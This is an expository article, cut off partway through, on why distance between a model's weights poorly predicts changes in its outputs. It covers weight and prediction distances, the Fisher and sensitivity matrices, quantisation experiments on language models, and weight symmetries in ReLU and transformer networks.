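# Distance in Parameter Space and Changes in a Model's Predictions

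## What it means for weights, or predictions, to be far apart

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, which are called either weights or parameters. We can write it as f(x; w), where x is the input (such as a loan application or a photograph), w is the list of weights, and f(x; w) is the prediction. A simple credit model may have a dozen weights, while a large language model has billions.

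Training sets a model's weights. An algorithm starts from initial values, usually random, and adjusts them step by step to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. Retraining repeats this process with newer data, different settings or just a different random start, and produces a replacement model. Fine-tuning continues training from a finished model's weights on further examples, usually fewer and more specialised.

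To measure how different two versions of a model are, with weights w and w′, one can compare either their weights or their outputs. These comparisons can give very different answers, and there are several ways to make each one.

### Distances between weights

Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Another measure is the size of the largest change in any single weight. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) treats both as members of one family and gives a small example of the second. One model computes its score as −x₁ + x₂, and another as 0.8x₁ + x₂. The weight on x₁ changes from −1 to 0.8 and the weight on x₂ stays the same, so the largest single change is 1.8. The Euclidean distance is also 1.8, but only because just one weight changed. If a million weights each change by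 0.001, the largest single change is 0.001 and the Euclidean distance is 1.

Neither measure takes account of how big the weights were to begin with. Relative distance does: it divides the size of the change by the size of the weights, usually one layer at a time (a layer is one of the successive stages of a neural network, with its own matrix of weights). Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, argued that Euclidean distance misses the layered structure of a network, in which each stage acts on the output of the one before. Their toy case is a "network" that multiplies its input by two numbers, f(x) = a·b·x. Put in some values. If a and b are both 1 and each grows by 0.1, the output goes from x to 1.21x. If a is 100 and b is 0.01, the function is the same as before, but adding 0.1 to each now takes the output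 from x to about 11x. The Euclidean distance is 0.14 both times. The relative changes are 10 percent and 10 percent in the first case, 0.1 percent and 1,000 percent in the second. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the relative change in the output is at most

(1 + |Δa|/|a|) × (1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1,

where Δ marks the change in each number. That comes to 21 percent and 1,001 percent, which is exactly what happens here.

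The spectral distance between two versions of a layer is the largest factor by which the matrix of weight changes can stretch any input. In a layer with a 100-by-100 weight matrix, adding 0.1 to each of the 100 diagonal entries is a change of Euclidean size 1, and so is adding 0.01 to all 10,000 entries. The diagonal change alters the layer's output by a tenth of the input's length, so its spectral distance is 0.1. The evenly spread change can alter the output by the input's full length, and does so when all the input's entries are equal, so its spectral distance is 1. Measuring by the largest change to any single weight reverses the order, giving 0.1 for the diagonal change and 0.01 for the even one. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proposes controlling the spectral size of each update in training, because it governs how much a layer's output changes. That argument requires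 the layer's inputs to line up with the directions that the matrix stretches most; otherwise, the spectral distance gives only the largest possible change in output for an input of a given length.

### Distances between predictions

The simplest prediction distance is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models predict different classes. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey of such measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that the models' accuracy limits how high this rate can be. Two models that are each wrong on 5 percent of inputs can disagree on at most 10 percent of them, so a low disagreement rate between two accurate models partly reflects their accuracy. Two equally accurate models can still disagree, since they may make their mistakes on different inputs.

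Most classifiers output probabilities, so one can compare two models' probabilities directly. The mean absolute difference in probability is the size of the gap between the two models' probabilities on each input, averaged over the inputs. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* to express the idea that two models can differ greatly and still perform almost alike.

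KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares whole probability distributions. If one model assigns probability p(c) to each class c and the other assigns q(c), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) ),

with the sum running over the classes. Grosse (2022), in *Neural Net Training Dynamics*, a University of Toronto course, gives the standard reading: it is the message length one wastes by encoding data from p with a code designed for q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it isn't symmetric, so strictly speaking it isn't a distance at all. For two models, one averages it over inputs like the other measures.

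These measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For example, a lender might approve any applicant whose predicted probability of approval is 0.5 or above. For Ana, the old model predicts 0.9 and the new one predicts 0.6. The decision on her loan stays the same, though her probability drops by 0.3 and the KL divergence from old to new is 0.23 (in natural logarithms; in the other direction it is 0.31). Ben's probability drops by only 0.02, from 0.51 to 0.49, with a KL divergence of 0.0008, but the decision on his loan flips. Over the two applicants, the disagreement rate is 50 percent, all of it due to Ben, and the mean absolute difference in probability is 0.16, nearly all of it due to Ana.

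All of these are averages over inputs, so they are undefined until a distribution of inputs is specified. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines the distance between two networks as the expected gap between their outputs on inputs from a stated distribution. The gap can be Euclidean distance for models that predict quantities, or KL divergence for models that predict classes. The choice of distribution matters in practice because, as Klabunde and colleagues warn, two models may look alike on a test set merely because its inputs are easy, and differ on unfamiliar ones.

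The distance between two models' predictions is usually averaged over realistic inputs. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) explicitly uses real data rather than all possible inputs, and reports that a few hundred examples are generally enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent. Averaging over all possible inputs would be a strange standard, because almost every point in the 784-dimensional space of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images looks like static.

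Realistic inputs lie in a region of input space called the data manifold. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) make the common assumption that this region has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training examples all come from the manifold, so training determines how the model's output varies along it but does little to constrain how the output varies in other directions.

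### Two features that are always equal

A model with two weights is enough to show how far the two kinds of distance can separate. Let

f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and suppose that in all the data the two features are equal. Perhaps someone recorded the same quantity twice under different names. Every realistic input then has the form (t, t), and the data manifold is a diagonal line through the plane of possible inputs. On that line the output is (w₁ + w₂)·t. Only the sum of the weights matters.

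With weights (1, 1), the model outputs 2t. Changing the weights to (6, −4) keeps their sum at 2, so the output is still 2t and every prediction on the data is exactly the same. The weights have moved by (5, −5), a Euclidean distance of √50, or about 7.07, which is five times the length of the original weight vector. The weights (1 + k, 1 − k) give the same predictions on the data for any k, so the weights can move any distance without changing those predictions.

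The change would be noticeable at the input (1, 0), where the function's value has gone from 1 to 6. The function is defined there even though the two features are always equal in realistic cases.

A shorter move, from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), changes the output on the data from 2t to 2.2t, so every nonzero prediction changes by 10 percent. This move is 0.14 long, a fiftieth of the length of the other move.

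| Move from (1, 1) | Euclidean distance | Largest single change | Relative distance | Change in predictions on the data | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to (6, −4) | 7.07 | 5 | 500% | none | 1 → 6 |
| to (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 1 → 1.1 |

All the parameter distances in the table rank the moves in the same order, which is the wrong order for judging changes in predictions on the data. (For a single row of weights, spectral distance equals Euclidean distance.) Prediction distance depends on the inputs. For the same two models, with weights (1, 1) and (6, −4), the mean absolute difference in output is 0 over the data, 0.05 if one input in a hundred is (1, 0) and the rest are realistic, and 5 if every input is (1, 0).

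Ordinary training can produce this pair. Suppose the inputs have the form (t, t), the correct answer is always 2t, and the algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts at (5, −5) ends at (6, −4). The two runs differ only in their starting weights, and they fit the examples equally well.

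Anders and colleagues describe essentially the same example in a bank. Their credit model takes an applicant's gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which under a flat tax is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decisions. The weights change from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), a Euclidean distance of about 1,077. An auditor who judges the model by the size of its weights would now conclude that it depends mostly on money and hardly at all on gender. Off the manifold, the two versions give very different scores. A woman with an income of 1 and no tax paid is rejected under the old weights with a score of −0.8, but her score under the new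 ones is 399.2.

Grosse told his students that Euclidean distance between weights "isn't very meaningful" because neural networks are complicated nonlinear functions. They are, but the problem also occurs with a plain weighted sum, as in both of these examples. It doesn't require a contrived dataset either. Benjamin and colleagues measured how far an image classifier's weights and outputs moved between one pass over the data and the next. For most of training, the two distances were negatively correlated, so the passes that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less.

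### Reasoning about updated models

This matters because some people rely on weights staying close. Lenders are the clearest case. A lender may give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the decision. In an example from Hamman and colleagues, the applicant is told to earn 10,000 more and does so, but the lender has since updated the model, and the new version still rejects the application. Promising that such advice will survive an update requires an assumption about the update. According to the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), the first work on such updates assumed that the weights change by no more than a small constant. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* defends this kind of assumption by arguing that regularly retrained models probably see "only small changes at each update".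 That seems reasonable if retraining starts from the old weights and adds a few new records, but much less so if it starts from random values. The approach is still in use. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), the guarantee is tighter the less the update shifts the probability distribution over the weights.

A regulator who has examined one version of a credit model faces a similar decision about whether the findings still apply to the next version. The move to (1.1, 1.1) is a reason not to assume they do just because the weights have barely changed, and the bank's tax feature shows that a large change in weights doesn't necessarily mean the model's predictions have changed.

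Developers who want a model to keep its earlier skills during fine-tuning commonly penalise changes to its weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested how well various measures predict the loss of old skills, using a small network fine-tuned on handwritten digits and then checked on pictures of clothing. KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of the size of the weight change, including spectral distance, accounted for between 34 and 58 percent. I would not rely too heavily on the 96 percent figure for larger models.

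*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Higher KL divergence was correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another. However, there were only six data points for each combination of model and task.

The length of a move in weight space therefore doesn't determine how many predictions change, which can be all of them after a short move or none after a long one. This leaves open what does determine the change, and when a limit on the length of the move is still good enough to rely on.

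## How a small weight change alters predictions

For small changes in the weights, the effect on predictions follows from calculus. At any given input, each output of a model responds to each weight at some rate. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises an output by 0.003, the rate is 3. The Jacobian, J, is the table of these rates for one input, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Multiplying J by the list of weight changes, Δw, adds up their separate effects:

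change in output ≈ J Δw.

In the model with two equal features, f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is the matching feature. At a realistic input (t, t), the Jacobian is therefore the row (t, t), and multiplying it by the weight change gives an output change of t·(Δw₁ + Δw₂). That is 0 for the long move (5, −5) and 0.2t for the short move (0.1, 0.1). The calculation is exact here because the derivatives don't depend on the weights. A neural network's derivatives change with its weights, so the same calculation is reliable only for short steps.

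An output may rise on one input and fall on another, so one squares the changes before averaging them. The squared length of J Δw is Δwᵀ JᵀJ Δw, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Since Δw is the same for every input, only JᵀJ needs averaging:

average squared change in output ≈ Δwᵀ G Δw, with G = the average of JᵀJ over the inputs.

The sensitivity matrix G has a row and a column for each weight. Its diagonal entries give the effect of changing each weight alone, and its off-diagonal entries show whether the effects of two weights reinforce each other or cancel. If t² averages 1 in the example, all four entries of G are 1. The short move then gives 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04, the square of 0.2. The long move gives 25 + 25 − 25 − 25 = 0.

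This matrix is a form of the Gauss–Newton matrix used in research on training. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) explains the link by splitting the curvature of the training loss (how fast its slope changes) into two parts. The Gauss–Newton part depends only on J and the curvature of the loss function, and it equals G when the loss is half the squared error. The other part involves second derivatives of the network and is zero if the model is linear in its weights. G is far too large to write down for a real network, but well-developed methods for approximating Gauss–Newton matrices can be applied to it.

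### The version for probabilities

For a classifier, the natural distance is the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, derive its local form by expanding it as a series in Δw. The constant term is zero, because a distribution doesn't differ from itself. The term proportional to Δw is also zero: KL divergence is never negative, so it has its minimum at Δw = 0, where its slope must vanish. That leaves the squared term,

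KL ≈ ½ Δwᵀ F Δw,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) writes F as the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. Here p is the list of class probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and J describes the scores that the model converts into probabilities. With two classes and a single score, the middle factor is just p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so a given change in score matters less where the model is already confident.

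The formula is accurate for Ben, one of the two loan applicants, but less so for Ana. The score behind a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Ben's probability fell from 0.51 to 0.49, which takes his score from 0.04 to −0.04, and the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0008, the same as the exact KL divergence. Ana's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6, which lowers her score by 1.79. The formula gives ½ × 0.09 × 1.79² = 0.14, but the exact KL divergence is 0.23. Her change was too big for the formula, which uses the factor 0.09 throughout, even though the factor rises to 0.24 as her probability falls to 0.6.

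Grosse warns of a common mistake in computing F. The definition averages over answers drawn from the model's own predictions, but many studies use the correct answers in the training data instead, which gives a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher". If a model that predicts quantities fits every training example exactly, the loss has zero slope at each example, so the empirical Fisher is zero even though changing the weights can still alter the predictions.

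### Stiff and flat directions

G has as many eigenvectors as there are weights. These are directions at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue λ that is zero or positive. A step of length r along an eigenvector changes the output by an average squared amount of r²λ, so the typical (root-mean-square) change is r√λ. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with eigenvalues near zero are called flat. In the two-feature example, the direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 2 and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

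Suppose a model has a stiff direction with eigenvalue 100 and a flat direction with eigenvalue 0.0001. A step of length 1 along the flat direction changes the outputs by about 1 × √0.0001 = 0.01. A step a tenth as long along the stiff direction changes them by about 0.1 × √100 = 1, which is a hundred times as much.

A step has to stay very close to a flat direction to be harmless. Adding 0.01 along the stiff direction to the step of 1 along the flat one turns the step by just over half a degree. The squared output changes add up to 0.0001 + 0.01, so the outputs change by about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

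A copy of a model with approximately the right weights won't necessarily make similar predictions. In *ZeroMAG*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a network to generate the weights of adapters, small modules that extend an existing model of brain recordings. They point out that a small error matters far more in some weights than in others, so their training penalises differences in predictions as well as errors in the weights.

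Distances based on G or F also don't depend on the units of the weights. If a lender starts recording income in thousands, the weight on income must grow a thousandfold to give the same scores. Euclidean distances along that weight grow by the same factor, but ΔwᵀGΔw stays the same. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this property, with √(ΔwᵀFΔw) as the length of a step.

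### The worst direction and a random one

If the weights can move a distance r in any direction, the largest average squared change in output is

r² × λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. A random direction divides the squared length of the step among all n eigenvectors, with r²/n for each on average, so the expected value is

r² × trace(G)/n.

The trace of G is the sum of its eigenvalues and also the sum of its diagonal entries, so one can compute it without finding any eigenvectors.

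In a large model, a step in the worst direction can change the outputs far more than a step of the same length in a random direction. This is because most eigenvalues are tiny, since the data constrain far fewer directions than there are weights. Suppose a model has a million weights, with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest 0.0001, so the trace is about 200. A step of length 1 changes the outputs by about 10 in the worst direction and by about 0.014 in a random one, roughly 700 times less.

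Training doesn't move the weights at random, however. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the loss is always a combination of the rows of the Jacobian at the training examples. A plain gradient step therefore has no component along directions that are exactly flat on those examples, and it tends to be larger along the stiff ones. A model's predictions may change little under random noise but a great deal under a training update of the same size.

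The formula works fairly well for random noise. Orr and colleagues added noise to one weight matrix at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and compared the resulting KL divergence with a prediction from the diagonal of F. As predicted, matrices with larger diagonal entries were more sensitive. The average entry ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ in one matrix to 1.2 × 10⁻³ in another, both in the model's first layer, so noise of the same Euclidean length should cause about 6,000 times as much KL divergence in the second matrix as in the first. The predictions were less accurate for Google's Gemma 3 models, and were too high for some matrices in the early layers.

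Rounding errors are a harder case. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) tested the KL formula on quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Their basic prediction also used only the diagonal of F, which treats the errors in different weights as unrelated. This made little difference in most models, but when they rounded the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-32B to 4 bits per weight, the KL divergence was about five times the prediction. Nearly all the excess came from one matrix in the last layer, where the errors in two of the 25,600 columns lined up with the gradient. Lu and Ni then rounded the weights in that matrix up or down at random, which makes the individual errors larger on average. In a test with all errors scaled to a quarter of their full size, random rounding still cut the KL divergence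 due to that matrix by a factor of 15.

Another predictor includes the interactions between weights in the same matrix. It was tested on Mistral-7B, which belongs to a model family not used in the earlier tests. In all six settings, the measured KL divergence was 3 to 12 percent above the prediction. The diagonal alone would have done about as well there, since none of Mistral's matrices had the problem that including the interactions was meant to fix.

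### When a class flips

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a change in the scores doesn't always change the decision. The margin, m, is the gap between the top score and the runner-up, and another class has to gain at least m on the top one to overtake it. If the list of scores moves a Euclidean distance d, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most √2·d, which happens when one falls by d/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. The class can therefore flip only if

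d ≥ m/√2.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a flip. For example, raising every score by 5 leaves the ranking unchanged. In a model with a single score and a cut-off at zero, such as the lender's, the threshold is the score's distance from zero. Ben's score had to fall by 0.04 to reach zero and fell by 0.08, so his prediction flipped. Ana's score fell by 1.79, less than the 2.20 needed, so her prediction stayed the same.

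Together with G, computed for the scores, the margin condition limits the disagreement rate. Markov's inequality caps how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. Here it implies that the squared change in scores reaches m²/2 on at most a share 2ΔwᵀGΔw/m² of the inputs. So, for any m one chooses,

disagreement rate ≤ share of inputs with margins below m + 2ΔwᵀGΔw/m².

The step of length 1 along the flat direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 gives ΔwᵀGΔw = 0.0001. At most 2 percent of inputs can then have a margin of at least 0.1 and still change class. The step of length 0.1 along the stiff direction gives ΔwᵀGΔw = 1, so the 2 percent limit applies only to margins of at least 10. Both limits assume that the local rule is accurate for these steps.

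### The two distances during training

In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues compared weight distance and output distance over an ordinary training run of a small six-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between one batch of examples and the next, the two distances were correlated late in training but less so early on, when the network was learning fastest. Between one epoch (a full pass over the data) and the next, they were negatively correlated, as described earlier. Distance from the starting weights had a clear positive relationship with distance from the starting outputs, but the slope changed during training.

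Under the local rule, the change in output per unit of weight change is √(uᵀGu), where u is the direction of the step. This ratio can vary during training because both u and G change. In this run, it started high, fell, and settled around the time the error on unseen images stopped improving, although the weights and outputs kept changing. Growing confidence may explain part of the fall, because Benjamin and colleagues compared probabilities, and probabilities near 0 or 1 respond less to changes in the scores. Some of the trends changed when they removed batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights), but the ratio still varied over the run.

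In one experiment, networks were trained from three different random starts. Their weights were far apart from the beginning, but the functions they computed were almost the same at first and changed in nearly the same way early in training.

### Estimating the change without the data

The distance between two models' outputs can be measured directly by running both on the same inputs, but this requires keeping the data, which privacy rules or storage costs may prevent. The alternative is to keep a summary of G or F. Plain Euclidean distance replaces the matrix with the identity matrix, which assumes that steps of equal length change the predictions equally in every direction. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known method for preserving a network's earlier skills, keeps only the diagonal. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports how well these approximations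 match the full Fisher matrix, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match up to an overall factor. The identity matrix scored about 0.01 and the diagonal about 0.09. The identity matrix would score 0.01 if one in every 10,000 eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix had the same large value and the rest were zero.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps more of the matrix. It treats each layer separately and stores two small matrices for it. One describes the signals entering the layer, and the other describes how the network's output responds to the signals leaving it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, KFAC stores two million numbers instead of a trillion.

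All these methods approximate the quadratic rule. Dhawan and colleagues found that even the exact rule can do poorly, because it doesn't account for how changes in successive layers multiply. Consider a network that multiplies its input by ten numbers in turn, all equal to 1. Doubling each number multiplies the output by 1,024, but the linear approximation behind the quadratic rule adds the ten effects and predicts a factor of 11.

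Their method, LAFTR (Linearized Activation Function Trick), keeps these products between layers and simplifies only the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. In the networks they studied, each unit passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, and LAFTR assumes that a unit lets a signal through in the new network whenever it did in the old one. The version that needs no stored examples keeps the mean and covariance of the inputs and the share of inputs for which each unit let the signal through. It treats the units as random gates that open with those probabilities and estimates the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs layer by layer.

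For pairs of trained networks, LAFTR's estimates were closer to the true distance than estimates from a linear approximation in the weights, and its advantage grew with network depth. When used as a penalty to prevent forgetting, LAFTR's data-free version reached an average accuracy of 99.6 percent on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, compared with 63.1 percent for EWC. The gain over exact linearisation was much smaller when both methods could use stored examples, with LAFTR scoring 78.3 percent and exact linearisation 77.6 percent on a harder series of photograph tasks.

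Porrello and colleagues instead fine-tune a linearised network, whose output is by definition the original output plus J Δw, so the quadratic formula with the full matrix G is exact at any distance. The holder of each dataset computes G for its own task in KFAC form and shares that instead of the data. Anyone who trains on another task can then penalise ΔwᵀGΔw to avoid disturbing the first task's outputs. Porrello and colleagues also merge the KFAC forms for many tasks into one, so the computing resources needed don't grow with the number of tasks. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) report in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* that a linearised network needs about twice the computing resources to run and may fit individual tasks less well. They train an ordinary network to imitate a linearised one, so the resulting network doesn't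 need the extra resources to run.

### Where the quadratic rule fails

The rule requires a small step, but how small depends on the model. Lu and Ni tested this by applying an eighth, a quarter, a half and then all of the rounding error. If the rule holds, the KL divergence should grow with the square of the scale. On Qwen3-8B it did, to within about 5 percent. On OLMo-2-7B with 4-bit rounding, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence rose from 1.05 at an eighth of the error to 1.35 at full size. The size of the KL divergence did not predict the rule's accuracy, since the full error produced a lower KL divergence on OLMo-2 (20.6 per text) than on Qwen3-8B (29.7). A guarantee for longer steps requires a limit on how fast the Jacobian can change.

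Shorter steps don't always make the predicted KL divergence more accurate. Lu and Ni also examined a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each fragment of text through a few of its many sub-networks. With 8-bit rounding, the KL divergence was about 4 times the predicted value for the full weight change and 27 times for a quarter of that change. The likely reason is that even a tiny weight change can switch a fragment to a different sub-network, which makes the output jump in a way the derivatives in J can't describe. Lu and Ni present this as an observation because a control for their planned test had failed.

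The choice of inputs also matters, because G is an average and a few inputs can dominate it. In Lu and Ni's tests, 5 percent of the texts accounted for up to 24 percent of the predicted KL divergence. For Qwen3-8B, the measured KL divergence was 85 to 88 percent of the prediction on one set of texts and 56 to 58 percent on another. Leaving out the top 5 percent of both the measured and predicted values brought the ratio to between 95 and 108 percent.

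The rule can fail completely on inputs that weren't used to compute G. In the two-feature model, G gives a change of zero for the move (5, −5), but the output at (1, 0) rises by 5. This happens because G contains no information about inputs whose features differ. The length of the step doesn't cause the error, since the model is linear and J Δw is exact at every input.

Task summaries like Porrello's protect only the tasks that people know about in advance, so Sommariva and colleagues compute G on a broad reference dataset instead. For vision models they use a 15 percent sample of ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled images, and for language models they use 100,000 samples of web text. They hypothesize that a large and varied enough dataset approximates the whole data manifold. This is plausible for new tasks built from ordinary photographs, but a direction that is flat on those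 photographs could still be stiff on medical scans.

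## Weight changes that leave every prediction the same

In the two-feature model, the move from (1, 1) to (6, −4) left the predictions unchanged only because the features were equal in all the data. Other weight changes, called symmetries, leave a network's output the same on every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones. If a symmetry turns one set of weights into another, both compute the same function, so testing the model's predictions cannot distinguish them.

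### Reordering hidden units

A network with one hidden layer between its input and output computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_h σ(w_h·x + b_h).

Each of the h hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant b (its bias), applies an activation function σ and multiplies the result by an output weight v. The network adds these results together, and their order doesn't matter, so swapping two units along with their weights and biases gives the same function. Ten units have about 3.6 million orderings, and a hundred have more than 10¹⁵⁷. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that the feedforward blocks of transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have this symmetry.

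Suppose that one unit has w = 3 and v = 1, and another has w = 1 and v = 2. Swapping them moves the weights a Euclidean distance of √10, or about 3.16, without changing any prediction. For this reason, people comparing two trained networks often match up their units first. Reordering units keeps the length of the weight vector the same, so it can move the weights by at most twice that length.

Networks that use the tanh activation function have a further symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

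### Rescaling across a ReLU unit

The ReLU activation function passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so

(v/c) · ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = v · ReLU(w·x + b).

One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing any prediction.

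A single unit with no bias computes v·ReLU(w·x), and its output stays the same if w is multiplied by any c > 0 and v is divided by c. Starting from w = 1 and v = 1, c = 10 gives the weights (10, 0.1), which are a Euclidean distance of √(9² + 0.9²), or 9.04, from the starting point. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) covers a distance of only 0.14 but raises the output by 21 percent for every positive input. Since c can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how far apart two sets of weights that compute the same function can be. Using relative distance doesn't solve the problem, since the move to (10, 0.1) changes w by 900 percent and v by 90 percent.

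Weight decay makes copies with very unequal weights less likely in practice. It penalises w² + v², which is smallest for a given product of w and v when the two weights are equal in size.

For short steps from (1, 1), the sensitivity matrix G gives the same flat direction as in the two-feature model, (1, −1). In that model, the weights can move any distance in this direction without changing a prediction, but here the weights that give the same predictions lie on the curve w·v = 1, and a straight step soon leaves it. Moving by (0.5, −0.5) changes w·v from 1 to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the output falls by a quarter.

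Batch normalisation divides each signal in a layer by its spread over a batch of examples, so multiplying the signal's incoming weights by a positive number doesn't change the predictions. No other weight has to change to compensate.

### Matrices inside attention

Transformers process text in small fragments, and their attention layers determine how much each fragment draws on the others. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies fragment i's signal xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and fragment j's signal xⱼ by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score for the pair is the product of the two:

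(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) xⱼ.

Only W_QᵀW_K affects the score. One can therefore take any invertible matrix A and replace W_Q with A·W_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K, because

(A·W_Q)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀW_K.

If the queries and keys have biases, these change in the same way, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows.

The head then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values W_V xⱼ, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Multiplying every value by an invertible matrix B also multiplies their average by B, so replacing W_V with B·W_V and W_O with W_O·B⁻¹ leaves the predictions the same. Swapping whole heads also leaves the predictions the same.

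If queries and keys have 128 entries each, A has 16,384 entries to choose. The choice is far more limited in the many language models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the fragment's position. A must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after those rotations. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations that meet this condition are separate ones within each pair, which leaves 64 angles to choose. *FPTQuant* (2025) points out that one can also scale up a pair's entries in the queries and scale them down in the keys by the same factor, which adds 64 scaling factors, for a total of 128 free numbers. RoPE doesn't affect the values, so B can still be any invertible matrix, although heads that share values must also share B.

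*Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete description of these symmetries for standard transformers, with and without RoPE. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 reorderings that preserve the output of an attention layer with only two heads of width four. Matching parts have to be reordered together, because reordering the entries of the queries but not those of the keys changes the output.

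These symmetries can affect methods that use a model's internal values. A language model can save memory by discarding some of the keys it has stored for earlier text, and the KeyDiff method chooses which ones by the angles between them. Replacing W_Q and W_K with equivalent matrices changes those angles, so two copies of the same model can discard different keys. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) proposes comparing two keys by the average squared change in attention scores when one replaces the other. This average is the same for every copy.

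### Units that never activate

A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A unit in the second hidden layer of a ReLU network receives signals that are never negative, so if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero whatever the network's input. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without changing a prediction, and so can its incoming weights as long as they stay negative. If a unit is inactive only on the training data, changing its weights could change some predictions, because an unusual input might activate it.

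Unlike reordering and rescaling, this freedom exists only at some settings of the weights. Zhao and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries. These symmetries make it harder to tell when two ReLU networks compute the same function. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that any ReLU network with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer has a region of weight space where reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries. In other regions, extra freedom can remain even when no narrower network of the same depth could compute the function.

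Their result also gives the maximum number of independent directions that change the function, which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights, including biases, so up to 79,410 directions can change the function. Rescaling accounts for only the other 100, but it can move the weights any distance without changing a prediction.

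### Flatness depends on the copy

A popular hypothesis is that a trained network does better on new data if it is at a flat minimum, where the training loss stays low as the weights change. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights undermines several measures of flatness.

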